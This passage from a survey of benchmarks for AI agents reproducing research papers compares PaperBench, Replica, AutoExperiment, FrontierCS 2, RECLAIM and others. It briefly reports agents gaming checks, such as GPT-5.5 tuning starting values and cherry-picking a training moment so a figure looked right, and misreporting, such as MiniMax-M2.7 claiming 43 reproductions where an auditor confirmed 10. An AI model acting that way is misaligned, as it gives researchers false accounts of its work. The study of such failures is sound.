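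| B | The code loads EuroSAT and measures test accuracy | Code | 1 | 1 |
| B | The script trains and tests on EuroSAT | Execution | 1 | 0 |
| B | The accuracy is close to 79.42% | Result | 2 | 0 |

The two branches score

$$s_A = \frac{1+1+1+0}{4} = 0.75 \qquad s_B = \frac{1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 + 2\cdot 0}{4} = 0.25$$

and the paper scores

$$\frac{2\cdot 0.75 + 3\cdot 0.25}{5} = 0.45$$

or 45%. If the script had installed the missing package and the run had then given the right accuracy, branch B would have scored 1 and the paper 90%. So a single line in the script can be worth 45 points. But the agent still gets 45% without having reproduced anything, whereas CORE-Bench would give it nothing.

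Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' repositories to score 100%, because these are often incomplete or buggy, and they lack the reproduction script.

### Scores in 2025

Starace and colleagues ran each model three times on each paper. Their main scaffold, BasicAgent, lets the model stop whenever it decides it has finished. A second scaffold, IterativeAgent, removes that option and repeatedly prompts the model to take only the next step.

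| Model and scaffold (2025) | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, BasicAgent | 6.0% | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 4.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BasicAgent | 3.2% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
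| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), IterativeAgent | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 8.5% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The agents earned almost all their marks for writing code. They wrote a lot of plausible code, but rarely got a full experiment to run on the clean machine and matched almost none of the papers' results. Their reproduction scripts ran for only five and a half minutes on average, although the evaluators allowed 12 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 21.0% therefore doesn't mean that it reproduced about a fifth of the papers.

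Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped well before the time limit, either because it treated the task as finished or because it met a problem it couldn't solve. Removing the option to stop nearly doubled o1's score and more than tripled o3-mini's, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and they don't consider any of these scores the best the models could achieve.

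Scores for a single paper also vary a lot between runs. On one paper about statistical inference, o3-mini in IterativeAgent scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4%.

### Comparison with PhD-level researchers

To find out what a good score would be, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. The team chose four of the papers and collected three independent attempts at each, giving participants the papers they felt most confident about. After a week, the team graded the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue. The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks in total, in most cases with the same kind of GPU as the agents. Like the agents, they could not use the authors' code, but they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

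On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, including time when experiments ran unattended. On the same papers, o1 averaged 26.6%. The fourth paper isn't in this comparison because the attempt on it ended after 24 hours.

The team also gave o1 an extended 36-hour run and graded its work at several points. It was ahead of the humans at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, when they were presumably still reading. After that its score hardly rose, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours. Over all 20 papers, the extra time raised o1's score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

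The comparison favors the humans because it sets the best of three human attempts against an average of o1's runs. Three papers are also too few for a general estimate of expert performance. The best human attempts earned 72.4% of the marks for code, 20.4% for execution and 8.9% for results. Even experts who spent 48 hours on a paper matched few of its results, so a low PaperBench score for results doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is bad at research.

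### Code-Dev, where nobody runs the code

Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour run of o1 on PaperBench cost about $400, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, before grading. To reduce the cost, they released a variant called PaperBench Code-Dev, which leaves out the clean run and has the judge mark only the Code Development requirements. Agents don't need a GPU for this variant, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

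Scores on Code-Dev are much higher, because the requirements that agents nearly always fail are gone. In the SharpZO example, branch A would still score 0.75, but branch B would keep only its first requirement, which the agent passed. The paper's score would be

$$\frac{2\cdot 0.75 + 3\cdot 1}{5} = 0.90$$

so the same submission gets 45% on the full benchmark and 90% on Code-Dev. In the real tests, o1 in IterativeAgent scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on Code-Dev.

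No reliable method converts between Code-Dev scores and full scores. For o1, the correlation between them was 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. Code-Dev also uses only the type of requirement that the judge marks least accurately. Starace and colleagues recommend it only as a rough first indication.

Later work has nevertheless used Code-Dev a lot, probably because it costs less. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) reported an average of 73.7% on it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ReproAgent scaffold is meant to keep an agent from losing track of what the paper requires. It first turns the paper into a list of things the code must do, such as "implement this loss term with this coefficient". It then searches related repositories, mostly those of papers in the bibliography, for details the paper leaves out. It assigns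 each item to a file, writes the files one by one, and checks them against the list and by running them. If a check fails, it repairs the affected files, for up to five rounds.

The blacklist still applies, so ReproAgent can't use the target paper's own repository, but it depends heavily on other people's code. In tests with a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, the full system scored 39.7%. Without the related repositories, it scored 21.6%, close to the 19.3% that BasicAgent got with the same model. Without the list of requirements, its score fell by 14.1 points. A high score on Code-Dev may therefore come largely from finding and adapting code for similar methods, which human researchers also do.

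ReproAgent's lead over other systems is less clear. A rival scaffold called DeepCode scored 73.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, only 0.2 points lower. Each system did better on ten of the 20 papers, and Hu and colleagues ran ReproAgent only once per paper, so the gap is too small to show which is better. The gain since 2025 is about 38 points, measured from the 35.4% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet in BasicAgent scored on code requirements alone, and it comes from a newer model as well as a better scaffold. Hu and colleagues list a baseline of 19.8% for that agent, which would make the gain 54 points, but its paper-by-paper scores are the ones Starace and colleagues reported for the full benchmark.

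ReproAgent's 73.7% is close to the 72.4% that the best human attempts earned for code, although those attempts covered only three papers. Stronger models than Claude Sonnet 4.5 were available by late 2026, so ReproAgent's score isn't an upper limit. The score also doesn't measure how many of the papers' results the generated code would reproduce, because Code-Dev has no marks for that.

### Reproducing one figure in an hour

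A benchmark can also save money by making the task smaller. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), also from August 2026, introduced Replica, a set of 310 tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one figure blacked out and has 60 minutes and a seventh of an H200 GPU to produce that figure by running the experiment. It may not download the original paper or use any code specific to it, but it may use code from the papers it cites.

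Many of the original experiments would take far longer than an hour, so the agent has to design smaller ones that still test the same claims, for example by using a smaller model or fewer repetitions. PaperBench puts less emphasis on this kind of judgement.

The result of a smaller experiment won't match the original numbers, so Replica has no fixed tolerance. A model judge, GPT-5.5, spends up to ten minutes on each attempt. It can read the code and the record of the agent's actions, run the code again, and compare the new figure with the original. It gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of five things:

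- how closely the figure resembles the original;
- how well the results support the paper's claim;
- whether the experiment is the one the paper describes;
- how well the agent used its time and computing power;
- whether the agent followed the rules and didn't cheat.

The score for the attempt is the average of the five. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate rubric for each task without seeing the hidden figure.

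Falck and colleagues used 242 of the tasks to train an agent called Faraday, rewarding attempts that the judge scored highly. Faraday, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, plans the experiments and leaves the programming to GPT-5.5. It scored higher than both GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, each working alone, on 73% of the tasks it had trained on. On the other 68 tasks, which come from papers that apply AI to fields such as chemistry and weather forecasting, it beat both on 60%. These percentages measure how often Faraday came first, not how often it reproduced the figure. On the 68 new tasks, its average score was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's.

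One of the training tasks, reproducing a figure from a 2002 paper on neural networks that learn precise timing, shows what the judge was looking for. At first, neither Faraday nor GPT-5.5 alone could get the network to train. Faraday's coding assistant tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5 alone chose starting values that pushed the network towards the desired behaviour, then picked a moment in training when the output looked right. A test that only compared figures might have accepted both results.

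But Faraday was trained to score well with the same kind of judge that later graded it, so it matters whether human experts agree with that judge. Falck and colleagues paid researchers to rank attempts at ten tasks on which their judge and a simpler one disagreed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.19, and agreement among the experts was only 0.30. So even specialists differ a lot over what makes a good reproduction, at least in cases where the two judges disagree. In a second study, experts ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons. But Falck and colleagues had picked only attempts where the judge already put Faraday well ahead, and they say the study can't show which agent people prefer on average.

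Faraday has no PaperBench score from this work. Falck and colleagues suggest that training on a wider range of tasks might make it possible to test Faraday on PaperBench.

### Repeated runs in which the agent sets the standard

PaperBench and Replica both hide the marking scheme from the agent. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (July 2026) had the agent write its own. They ran GPT-5.4 in Codex three times on each of four papers that apply machine learning to physical systems. Two introduced physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve equations from physics, and a third introduced SINDy, a method for discovering equations from data. The fourth, which Bilionis co-wrote, combines physical laws with uncertain measurements. The agent had the papers' source files and any public datasets, but not the authors' code.

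The agent began by listing the claims it had to reproduce. Before judging each result, it had to record what would count as a match. A separate program then checked that every match came from a recorded run, that the agent hadn't copied a figure from the paper, and that the result appeared in a final report. The program marked a paper as complete only when every listed claim had a match. If the agent stopped too soon, it received a prepared message telling it to continue.

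All twelve runs finished, in between 1.2 and 13.0 hours, and matched all 158 claims. This perfect score is weak evidence on its own, because the agent chose both the claims and the criteria. Those choices varied between runs. On one paper, the agent listed 8, 8 and 25 claims in its three runs. On another, the three runs used the same type of criterion for only 5 of the 11 claims that Hans and Bilionis compared.

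Hans and Bilionis therefore did a stricter check of their own. They set a fixed error threshold for each of 13 numerical claims, based on the accuracy reported in the paper. With three runs per claim, the agent's results passed 37 of 39 checks. The two failures had errors of 4.8%, where the threshold was 1%, and 16.4%, where it was 10%. The agent had accepted both as matches.

Even results that passed could vary widely between runs. The agent's error on one coefficient was 7.3% in the first run, 0.14% in the second and 0.014% in the third. Some variation is unavoidable because the papers often don't report random seeds or the exact training samples.

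The agent passed 37 of 39 checks, far better than the agents of 2025 did on PaperBench's results, but the papers were very different. The agent could reproduce two of the four on a laptop. The papers on physics-informed networks and SINDy are among the best known in their field and have many published implementations. GPT-5.4 had very likely seen some of that code in training and would probably do worse on an unfamiliar paper.

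## Tasks that supply part of the code

Many tests fall between rerunning the authors' code and reimplementing a paper from scratch. The agent may get a repository with a few functions deleted, or it may get none of the authors' code but have all the necessary software installed.

An evaluator can supply more than code. For SharpZO, an evaluator could separately give or withhold the EuroSAT images, CLIP's pretrained weights, a working installation of the software, the command that starts the experiment, and the target of 79.42%. An agent that was also given the 512 numbers that the authors' training produced could skip the training and just measure the accuracy. Released models saved one agent in Nadgir and colleagues' study more than ten days of training.

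Five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 supply different parts of this list. AutoExperiment (Kim and colleagues) deletes between one and five functions. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) deletes one function and tests its replacement on prepared inputs, and *LMR-BENCH* (2025) has a similar design. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) deletes a paper's main contribution, and the agent must write something better. *PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026) supplies scientific software but no solution. The table puts all five between CORE-Bench and PaperBench.

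| Benchmark | Paper | Authors' code | Data | Working environment | Run command | Target result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (Hard) | No | All | Yes | No | No | No |
| AutoExperiment | Yes, without its numerical results | All but one to five functions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SciReplicate-Bench, LMR-Bench | Yes | All but the missing function | – | – | – | – |
| FrontierCS 2 | Not mentioned | All but the main contribution | Partly | Yes | – | No |
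| PaperBenchX | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | No | In the paper |
| PaperBench | Yes | None | No | No | No | In the paper |

A dash means the evaluators run the code themselves, so the agent can submit its work without that item. For FrontierCS 2, "partly" means the final test data are hidden.

The benchmarks don't form a single scale from easy to hard. CORE-Bench Hard supplies all the code without a working environment, while PaperBenchX supplies a working environment without the code. Who withheld the code also matters. When evaluators delete part of a working repository, they know that a solution exists. RECLAIM's tiers depend on what the authors released, so some of its papers may have no working public code.

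### Deleting one function, then two

AutoExperiment varies the amount of missing code and keeps the other inputs the same. Kim and colleagues chose four machine learning papers that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge had covered, so they knew that other people could replicate the results. Two of the papers are about explaining the decisions of image classifiers, one is about text-to-image generation and one is about fairness in recommendations. From each repository, the team picked between 14 and 33 functions that contain core logic and without which the experiments crash. The 85 functions have an average length of 26 lines.

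In each task, Kim and colleagues remove the code inside one to five functions from the same repository. The agent has to write the missing code, run the experiments with the supplied command and report the results. It has 50 actions, 30 minutes and $1 of model use. An attempt passes only if every result is within 5% of the original code's result. They shortened some of the experiments, for example by training for fewer steps, so the target results sometimes differ from those in the paper.

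Kim and colleagues published the log of one attempt by GPT-4o. The paper was about training image classifiers to base their decisions on the object in a picture and not on the background. The missing function had to calculate

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{h,w}\left(1-M_{hw}\right)\hat{A}_{hw}^{2}$$

where $\hat{A}_{hw}$ is the normalized importance of the point in row $h$ and column $w$, and $M_{hw}$ is 1 inside a box around the object and 0 outside it. The sum grows when the classifier relies on anything outside the box. The agent read the paper, opened the file with the gap and wrote a few lines of code. It decided to normalize the importance values by dividing them by the largest one. The first run crashed because some of the data was in the GPU's memory and some in the computer's main memory. The agent fixed this and started the script again.

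Crashes like this were common. Agents' first attempts failed to run 69.4% of the time, so debugging mattered a lot. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the one-function tasks when it could choose its own actions, but only 8.3% when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

| Model | One function deleted | Two functions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% |
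| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% |

Pass rates kept falling as more functions went missing, and with five deleted, most models passed almost nothing.

Arithmetic explains some of the drop from one function to two. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of getting each function right, and the two chances are independent, it should get both right $0.365^2 = 13.3\%$ of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actual rate was 9.6%. The other three models also fell short of their predicted rates, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only half a point below its 10.1%.

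There are plausible reasons why two missing functions would be harder than the arithmetic implies:

- The limits on actions, time and money stay the same, while the agent has twice as much to write. It also has more experiments to run, 8.69 on average compared with 6.08.
- After a crash, the agent has to work out which of its two functions is at fault.
- Each function may contain a clue about how the other should work, and now both are gone.
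- Two errors that each shift a result by less than 5% can add up to more than 5%.

But the gap could also be due to chance. Kim and colleagues tested 94 of the 977 possible pairs, and nine passed (9.6%), where a 13.3% rate would have meant twelve or thirteen. The 95% confidence interval for nine passes out of 94 runs from about 5% to 17%. The pairs also draw on a different mix of papers than the single functions do. The largest repository supplies 33 of the 85 functions (39%) but 54% of the possible pairs. If its functions are harder than average, the pass rate for pairs would fall below 13.3% even if the functions had no effect on each other. The data clearly show that two functions are much harder than one, but they don't establish that combining functions adds difficulty beyond that of each function on its own.

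Deleting five functions of average length removes about 130 lines and leaves the agent with much of the code. In the smallest repository, the agent keeps nine of the 14 selected functions, and in the largest it keeps 28 of 33. It also keeps all the code that Kim and colleagues did not select, the file structure, and descriptions of each missing function's inputs and outputs. A reimplementation task removes all of this help, along with the installed software and the run command.

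The models are also old. The newest in the table came out in early 2025, and current agents would presumably do much better.

### The surrounding code helps more than the paper

The missing functions carry out methods described in the paper, but GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper when only one function was missing. It passed 35.3% of the tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task in 85. Kim and colleagues found that the agent could often infer a missing function from the rest of the code. As they deleted more functions, scores fell faster without the paper, and with four missing, an agent without the paper passed no tasks.

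Removing the surrounding code hurt performance far more. In a separate test, the pass rate fell from 36.1% when the model had the whole repository to 13.9% when it couldn't see the rest of the repository.

The formula in the SharpZO paper, for example, doesn't fully specify the mask. If an evaluator deleted only the function that calculates the mask, the code that calls this function would probably show that the mask has 512 entries, each one or zero, and the pruning ratio of 0.5 might appear in the same line. The agent would no longer need the appendix. The remaining code can therefore supply much of what the paper leaves unspecified, so a high score on this type of task is weak evidence that an agent can work from a written description.

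Xiang and colleagues measured the value of the code more directly. SciReplicate-Bench has 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing, all published in 2024. For each task, the team moved the paper's core algorithm into a function of its own, removed all randomness and deleted the function. The model always gets the passage that describes the algorithm and a description of the function's inputs and outputs. A task counts only if the new function gives the right output in all ten test cases. The researchers then varied what else the model could use. These are the scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models they tested:

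| What the model could use besides the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The rest of the paper and the works it cites | 5% |
| The repository, web search and a tool for running code | 32% |
| All of these | 39% |

Access to the paper didn't help without the repository, but added seven points with it. Some of the jump from 7% to 32% must come from being able to run code and fix errors, so it doesn't measure the repository's effect alone. Averaged over all the models, 80.3% of attempts with only the description had what Xiang and colleagues call syntax errors, compared with 24.9% of attempts with everything available. The remaining errors came mostly from using the repository's other functions incorrectly.

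The models seem to have understood the algorithms better than these scores suggest. Xiang and colleagues asked the models to comment each step of the code they wrote, then compared the steps and the connections between them with an annotated version of the original code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.73 with only the description and 0.79 with all the tools. This measure is rough because GPT-4o matched the comments to the original steps, but it suggests that the main difficulty was fitting an algorithm into someone else's code.

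Even with the repository, some information was missing. Xiang and colleagues compared every description with the original function and listed what the authors had left out or described differently, such as settings, ways to avoid dividing by zero, and how to split the data. Giving DeepSeek-V3 this list raised its score from 22% to 47%. GPT-4o mini and o3-mini gained only four or five points, so they apparently had other problems.

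*LMR-BENCH* is similar, with 28 tasks from 23 papers on language models. The definition of each missing function comes with any additional steps needed to implement it, which should make up for some of what the paper omits. The benchmark evaluates the code using both unit tests, which check a function's output on prepared inputs, and a model judge.

### When the agent has to beat the original

For FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues take the code released with a paper and delete whatever implements its main contribution, leaving everything that the contribution depends on. They built 47 of the benchmark's 48 tasks this way. The tasks cover 13 areas of computer science, such as databases, cryptography and robotics. An agent passes only if its own code beats the paper's original code.

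One task uses the code for SVG-EAR, a method for speeding up AI video generation. Most of a video model's running time goes to attention, a calculation that relates each part of the video to the others. SVG-EAR does some of this calculation exactly and estimates the rest. Mang and colleagues delete the code that chooses which parts to calculate exactly and the code that estimates the others. They leave the names of the missing functions and the calls to them in place, and the agent may edit only the files that held the deleted code. To pass, the agent's version must run in at most 96% of the original's time and stay close to the original on three measures of image quality.

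An agent that restored the authors' code exactly would fail, because it would be no faster than the original. None of the 12 agents passed this task. Most beat the original's time on every test video, but none kept all three quality measures within the limits throughout.

The agent has five hours per task. It can submit a version at any time and get back a score on development tests. It then picks a final version, which the evaluators run on tests that include data the agent has never seen. The agent has no internet access, so it can't download the deleted code. Some of that code has been public for years, so a model may remember it from training, but a remembered copy isn't enough when the agent has to do better than the original.

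Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%) in the October 2026 paper. Every other agent passed fewer than half, and all agents failed the same 16 tasks. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December the public leaderboard covered 20 models, with Claude Opus 5.5 still first at 28 and both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 26. Gemini 4 Argon had passed fewer than 24 in the October paper, so the leaderboard presumably includes newer runs. Each agent in the October paper attempted each task only once, so a lead of two tasks means little.

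The pass rate on FrontierCS 2 doesn't measure how often agents reproduce a paper, because an agent can implement the paper's idea correctly but fail because its code is too slow, or pass using a different idea. One task is based on QuarterPIR, a system that lets someone look up a database entry without revealing to the server which one. In the original, every reply includes a long list of correction values, although the user needs only one of them. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the list with two checksums, a technique that some disk arrays use to recover lost data. This made the messages much shorter than in the original, and the agent passed.

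In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 designed a circuit that decides which packet a network switch sends next. It was faster than the paper's circuit at every size tested, but it doesn't work at the largest sizes that one was built for. A researcher trying to reproduce the paper would probably not accept the new circuit as a substitute.

An evaluator can also give the agent a complete, working script and ask it to reproduce a known improvement. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) is based on a public competition to train a GPT-2 model in the shortest time. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent gets the previous record holder's training script, sometimes with a hint, and has to reproduce the next speed improvement.

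### Installed software, but no solution

In 2024, installing the software was the main obstacle on CORE-Bench Hard. PaperBenchX comes with the software installed and leaves the agent to write the experiment. It has 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, materials science and robotics. The agent gets the paper, a description of which experiment to reproduce and what to hand in, a starter submission, and a computer with the field's simulation software and the data. It doesn't get the rubric or the solution that an expert wrote to check that the task is possible.

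As in PaperBench, results count only if the agent's script produces them again in a clean run. Programs check things like units and whether a number is within the tolerance, and GPT-5.6-sol judges requirements that need scientific interpretation. The agent can see the target values in the paper but not the tolerances. A task counts as fully reproduced if the agent earns more than 90% of the marks.

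The best of ten agents fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks (14%), and 71 tasks weren't fully reproduced by any agent. Average scores with partial credit were higher, between 27.5% and 59.1%. *PAPERBENCHX* includes recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, so outdated agents don't explain the low rate of full reproduction.

A working environment helps less here because the agent still has to decide what to simulate. For an optical device, it has to choose the geometry, boundary conditions, and grid resolution. If it chooses badly, the software may still run without errors and return plausible numbers for the wrong device. An agent in CORE-Bench doesn't have to make these choices because the authors' code already contains them.

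### An agent that rewrites a broken script

The mixed benchmarks determine in advance which code is missing, whereas nobody knows how much of an ordinary repository works until someone tries to run it. Suppose an agent gets the complete SharpZO repository and the training script crashes. An agent that replaces an outdated library call has clearly rerun the authors' code, but one that writes a new script from the paper has done much the same work as in a reimplementation task.

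Both cases are rerunning tasks, because the agent received the authors' code and had to run it. Classifying a benchmark by what the agent receives is practical, since the evaluator knows this before the agent starts. For a single result, it is more useful to ask whether the agent's changes affect the method. In the PyTorch capsule from CORE-Bench, agents changed the number of helper processes that load the data, which is not part of the classifier. An agent that rewrites SharpZO's gradient estimate has reimplemented part of the method. Although nobody planned it, the agent's task then resembles an AutoExperiment task with one function missing.

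Some changes are harder to classify. If the agent writes a new script to measure accuracy, the task is a rerun of the training and a reimplementation of the evaluation. The training method is still the authors', but the new script might use different test images or a different phrase to describe each class, and either could change the result. A match with 79.42% would be good evidence that the authors' training code works, but it wouldn't show that their evaluation script does.

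Kim and colleagues point out that an AutoExperiment agent could try to install extra packages, which would make the task slightly more like SUPER, though they didn't see any agent do this.

Evaluators can limit the problem by restricting or recording the agent's changes to the code. Mang and colleagues let the agent edit only certain files, and Nadgir and colleagues told it not to change the scientific logic. Salunkhe and colleagues ask for a list of every change, so readers can check whether a matching number came from the authors' method or the agent's version of it.

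## How success rates change when the authors' code is missing

An ideal test of how much an agent depends on the authors' code would give it the same paper once with the code and once without, and keep the target, time limit and marking the same. Few studies come close. AutoExperiment uses the same papers in both conditions but removes at most five functions. RECLAIM uses the same marking scale with and without code, but for different papers. One experiment changes only the information the agent receives, but it covers a single sociology article from 2014.

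In both RECLAIM and the sociology experiment, agents reproduced far fewer results without the authors' code. The size of the drop depends heavily on how closely a reproduced result has to match the published one.

### How RECLAIM compares papers

RECLAIM (September 2026) has 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers into tiers by what their authors had released, without deleting any code, so each tier is a situation a researcher might face in practice.

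| Tier | Papers | What the authors released | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 34 | Code, data and trained weights | Run the code, often just to evaluate a finished model |
| Retrain | 33 | Code and data, but no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it |
| Reimplement | 33 | No code (the data are public) | Write the method, then run the experiment |

The tiers are the same size, but papers without code are less common than the other kinds. Of the 687 conference papers the team managed to classify, 13% belonged in the Reimplement tier, 33% in Run and 44% in Retrain.

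Before any agent started, the team chose one target for each paper, the experiment that needs the least compute but still supports the paper's main claim. In 62 papers, the target is a specific number, like SharpZO's 79.42%. In most of the others, the agent has to beat a stated baseline or pass a threshold. Each task has its own GPU budget of up to 96 hours on an H100.

Four models each attempted every paper once, using the same simple scaffold. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, while Muse Spark 1.2 is available through Meta's online service.

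Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, audited the attempts. It read the logs and files from each run, traced the reported number back to the command that produced it, and recalculated the number from saved outputs if the record was unclear. It could not repeat the experiment. It scored each attempt from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as reproduced and 6 or 7 as partly reproduced. An attempt scored zero if the agent copied its number from the paper.

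The agents' own reports would have been a poor substitute for the auditor's verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, while the auditor found 27. To check the auditor, three people graded the 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing its scores. Against their grades, the auditor's F1 score for the "reproduced" verdict was 0.82, about as good as PaperBench's judge. The auditor can still be wrong, and a few wrong verdicts would noticeably change a rate based on four or five successes.

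### The rates with and without code

| Agent (2026) | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| All four | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) |

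Every agent did worst without code. The best success rate in each tier fell from 41% to 27% to 15%, but different agents achieved the 41% and the 15%.

A standard test shows how likely a gap like DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, from 41% to 12%, is to arise by luck. Suppose the agent is equally likely to succeed in both tiers. The best estimate of its success rate is then 18 of 67, or 26.9%. The test divides the observed difference by the amount that such differences typically vary by chance:

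$$z = \frac{\frac{14}{34}-\frac{4}{33}}{\sqrt{0.269\times 0.731\times\left(\frac{1}{34}+\frac{1}{33}\right)}} = \frac{0.291}{0.108} \approx 2.7$$

A value this far from zero would turn up by luck less than 1% of the time, so the two tiers almost certainly differ for this agent. The size of the difference is much less certain, with an estimate of 29 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 49.

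This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the code, because Run papers also come with trained weights. Comparing Retrain with Reimplement is fairer, since neither gives the agent a complete release. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 27% of Retrain papers and 12% of Reimplement papers, but z is only about 1.5, so luck could explain the difference. The evidence looks stronger when the four agents are combined. Their success rate was almost the same with weights (23%) as without them (22%), and it fell to 10% without code. But all four agents attempted the same papers, so the 132 results per tier are not independent.

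### What else differs between the tiers

No paper appears in more than one tier, so the gap may partly come from differences between the papers. Kohler and colleagues had agents write their own code to reproduce social-science papers and found that some papers were harder than others, whichever agent attempted them. For most papers, different agents' grades were within two steps of each other.

One difference between the tiers is the size of the experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the average target takes about 4 hours on an H100 in the Run tier, 12 in Retrain and 19 in Reimplement. Only one of the 48 attempts at the 12 papers needing the most compute succeeded. Eight of those papers are in the Reimplement tier and none are in Run.

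Leaving out the 12 papers would raise the combined success rate without code from 10% to 12% or 13%, depending on where the single success occurred. That is still only a little over half the Run rate of 23%, so the papers that needed the most computing explain a small part of the gap. The agents used only 6.2% of the computing time they had for these papers, so they did not run out. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers with larger experiments are also more complicated to reproduce.

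The targets also differ: 24 of the 34 in the Run tier are specific numbers, compared with 18 of 33 in the Reimplement tier, where more targets only require the agent to beat a baseline. Beating a baseline may be easier than matching a number, but the agent may also have to build the baseline, so it is hard to tell which tier this favours.

Two other factors push in opposite directions:

- Contamination could raise the scores in the Run and Retrain tiers but is less likely to help with papers whose authors never released any code.
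- The team's computers used ARM processors, and some of the authors' software had no ready-made version for them. This caused five of MiniMax-M2.7's failures in the Run tier. An agent that writes its own code has more freedom to choose software that works.

Authors who don't release code might also write less complete papers, or report results that nobody could reproduce. Raff's reimplementations are some evidence against this, because he succeeded about equally often whether or not the authors had released code, but the papers he tried were from 2017 or earlier. A human attempt at each paper would help to settle the question, but Salunkhe and colleagues didn't have one. In 76 runs, an agent carried out the right experiment and still missed the target, and nobody knows how many of those misses were the agent's fault.

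The rates also don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, having already spent $4,835 on the four agents they tested. The simple scaffold may also have affected the rates, since GPT-5.4's score on CORE-Bench nearly doubled in a different scaffold. Stronger agents would presumably do better in every tier, but RECLAIM's results don't show whether the gap between tiers would be wider or narrower for them.

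### One article, five levels of information

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences between papers by using only one, a 2014 article by the sociologists David Brady and Ryan Finnigan. Brady and Finnigan used surveys from wealthy countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy.

The agents had to reproduce 72 numbers from two of the article's tables. Each is an odds ratio, which describes how the odds of supporting a policy change with immigration. With it comes a z-score, which measures the strength of the evidence, and stars that mark statistical significance. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.5. They always had the survey data, and the other information increased in five steps:

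1. The research question, without the statistical model.
2. A description of the statistical model.
3. The description and the published tables.
4. The description, the tables and the authors' code.
5. Everything, including the full article and access to the web.

Both agents matched all the published values in steps 4 and 5, when they had the code. (The article misprints one significance marker, with two stars where the z-score justifies only one, and the 100% figure doesn't seem to reflect this.) The next table compares these results with step 3, where the agents had the most information they were given without the code.

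| What counts as a match | Claude Code, without code | Codex, without code | Either agent, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, z-score and stars all identical, to three decimals | Under 1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| Odds ratio identical, to three decimals | 14.7% | 56.9% | 100% |
| Same direction of effect and same stars | Over 91% | Over 91% | 100% |

Without the authors' code, Claude Code's success rate falls by more than 99 percentage points under the strictest tolerance but by less than nine under the loosest, even though the agent's work is the same in both cases. So a figure for how many points agents lose without the code means little unless the tolerance is also given.

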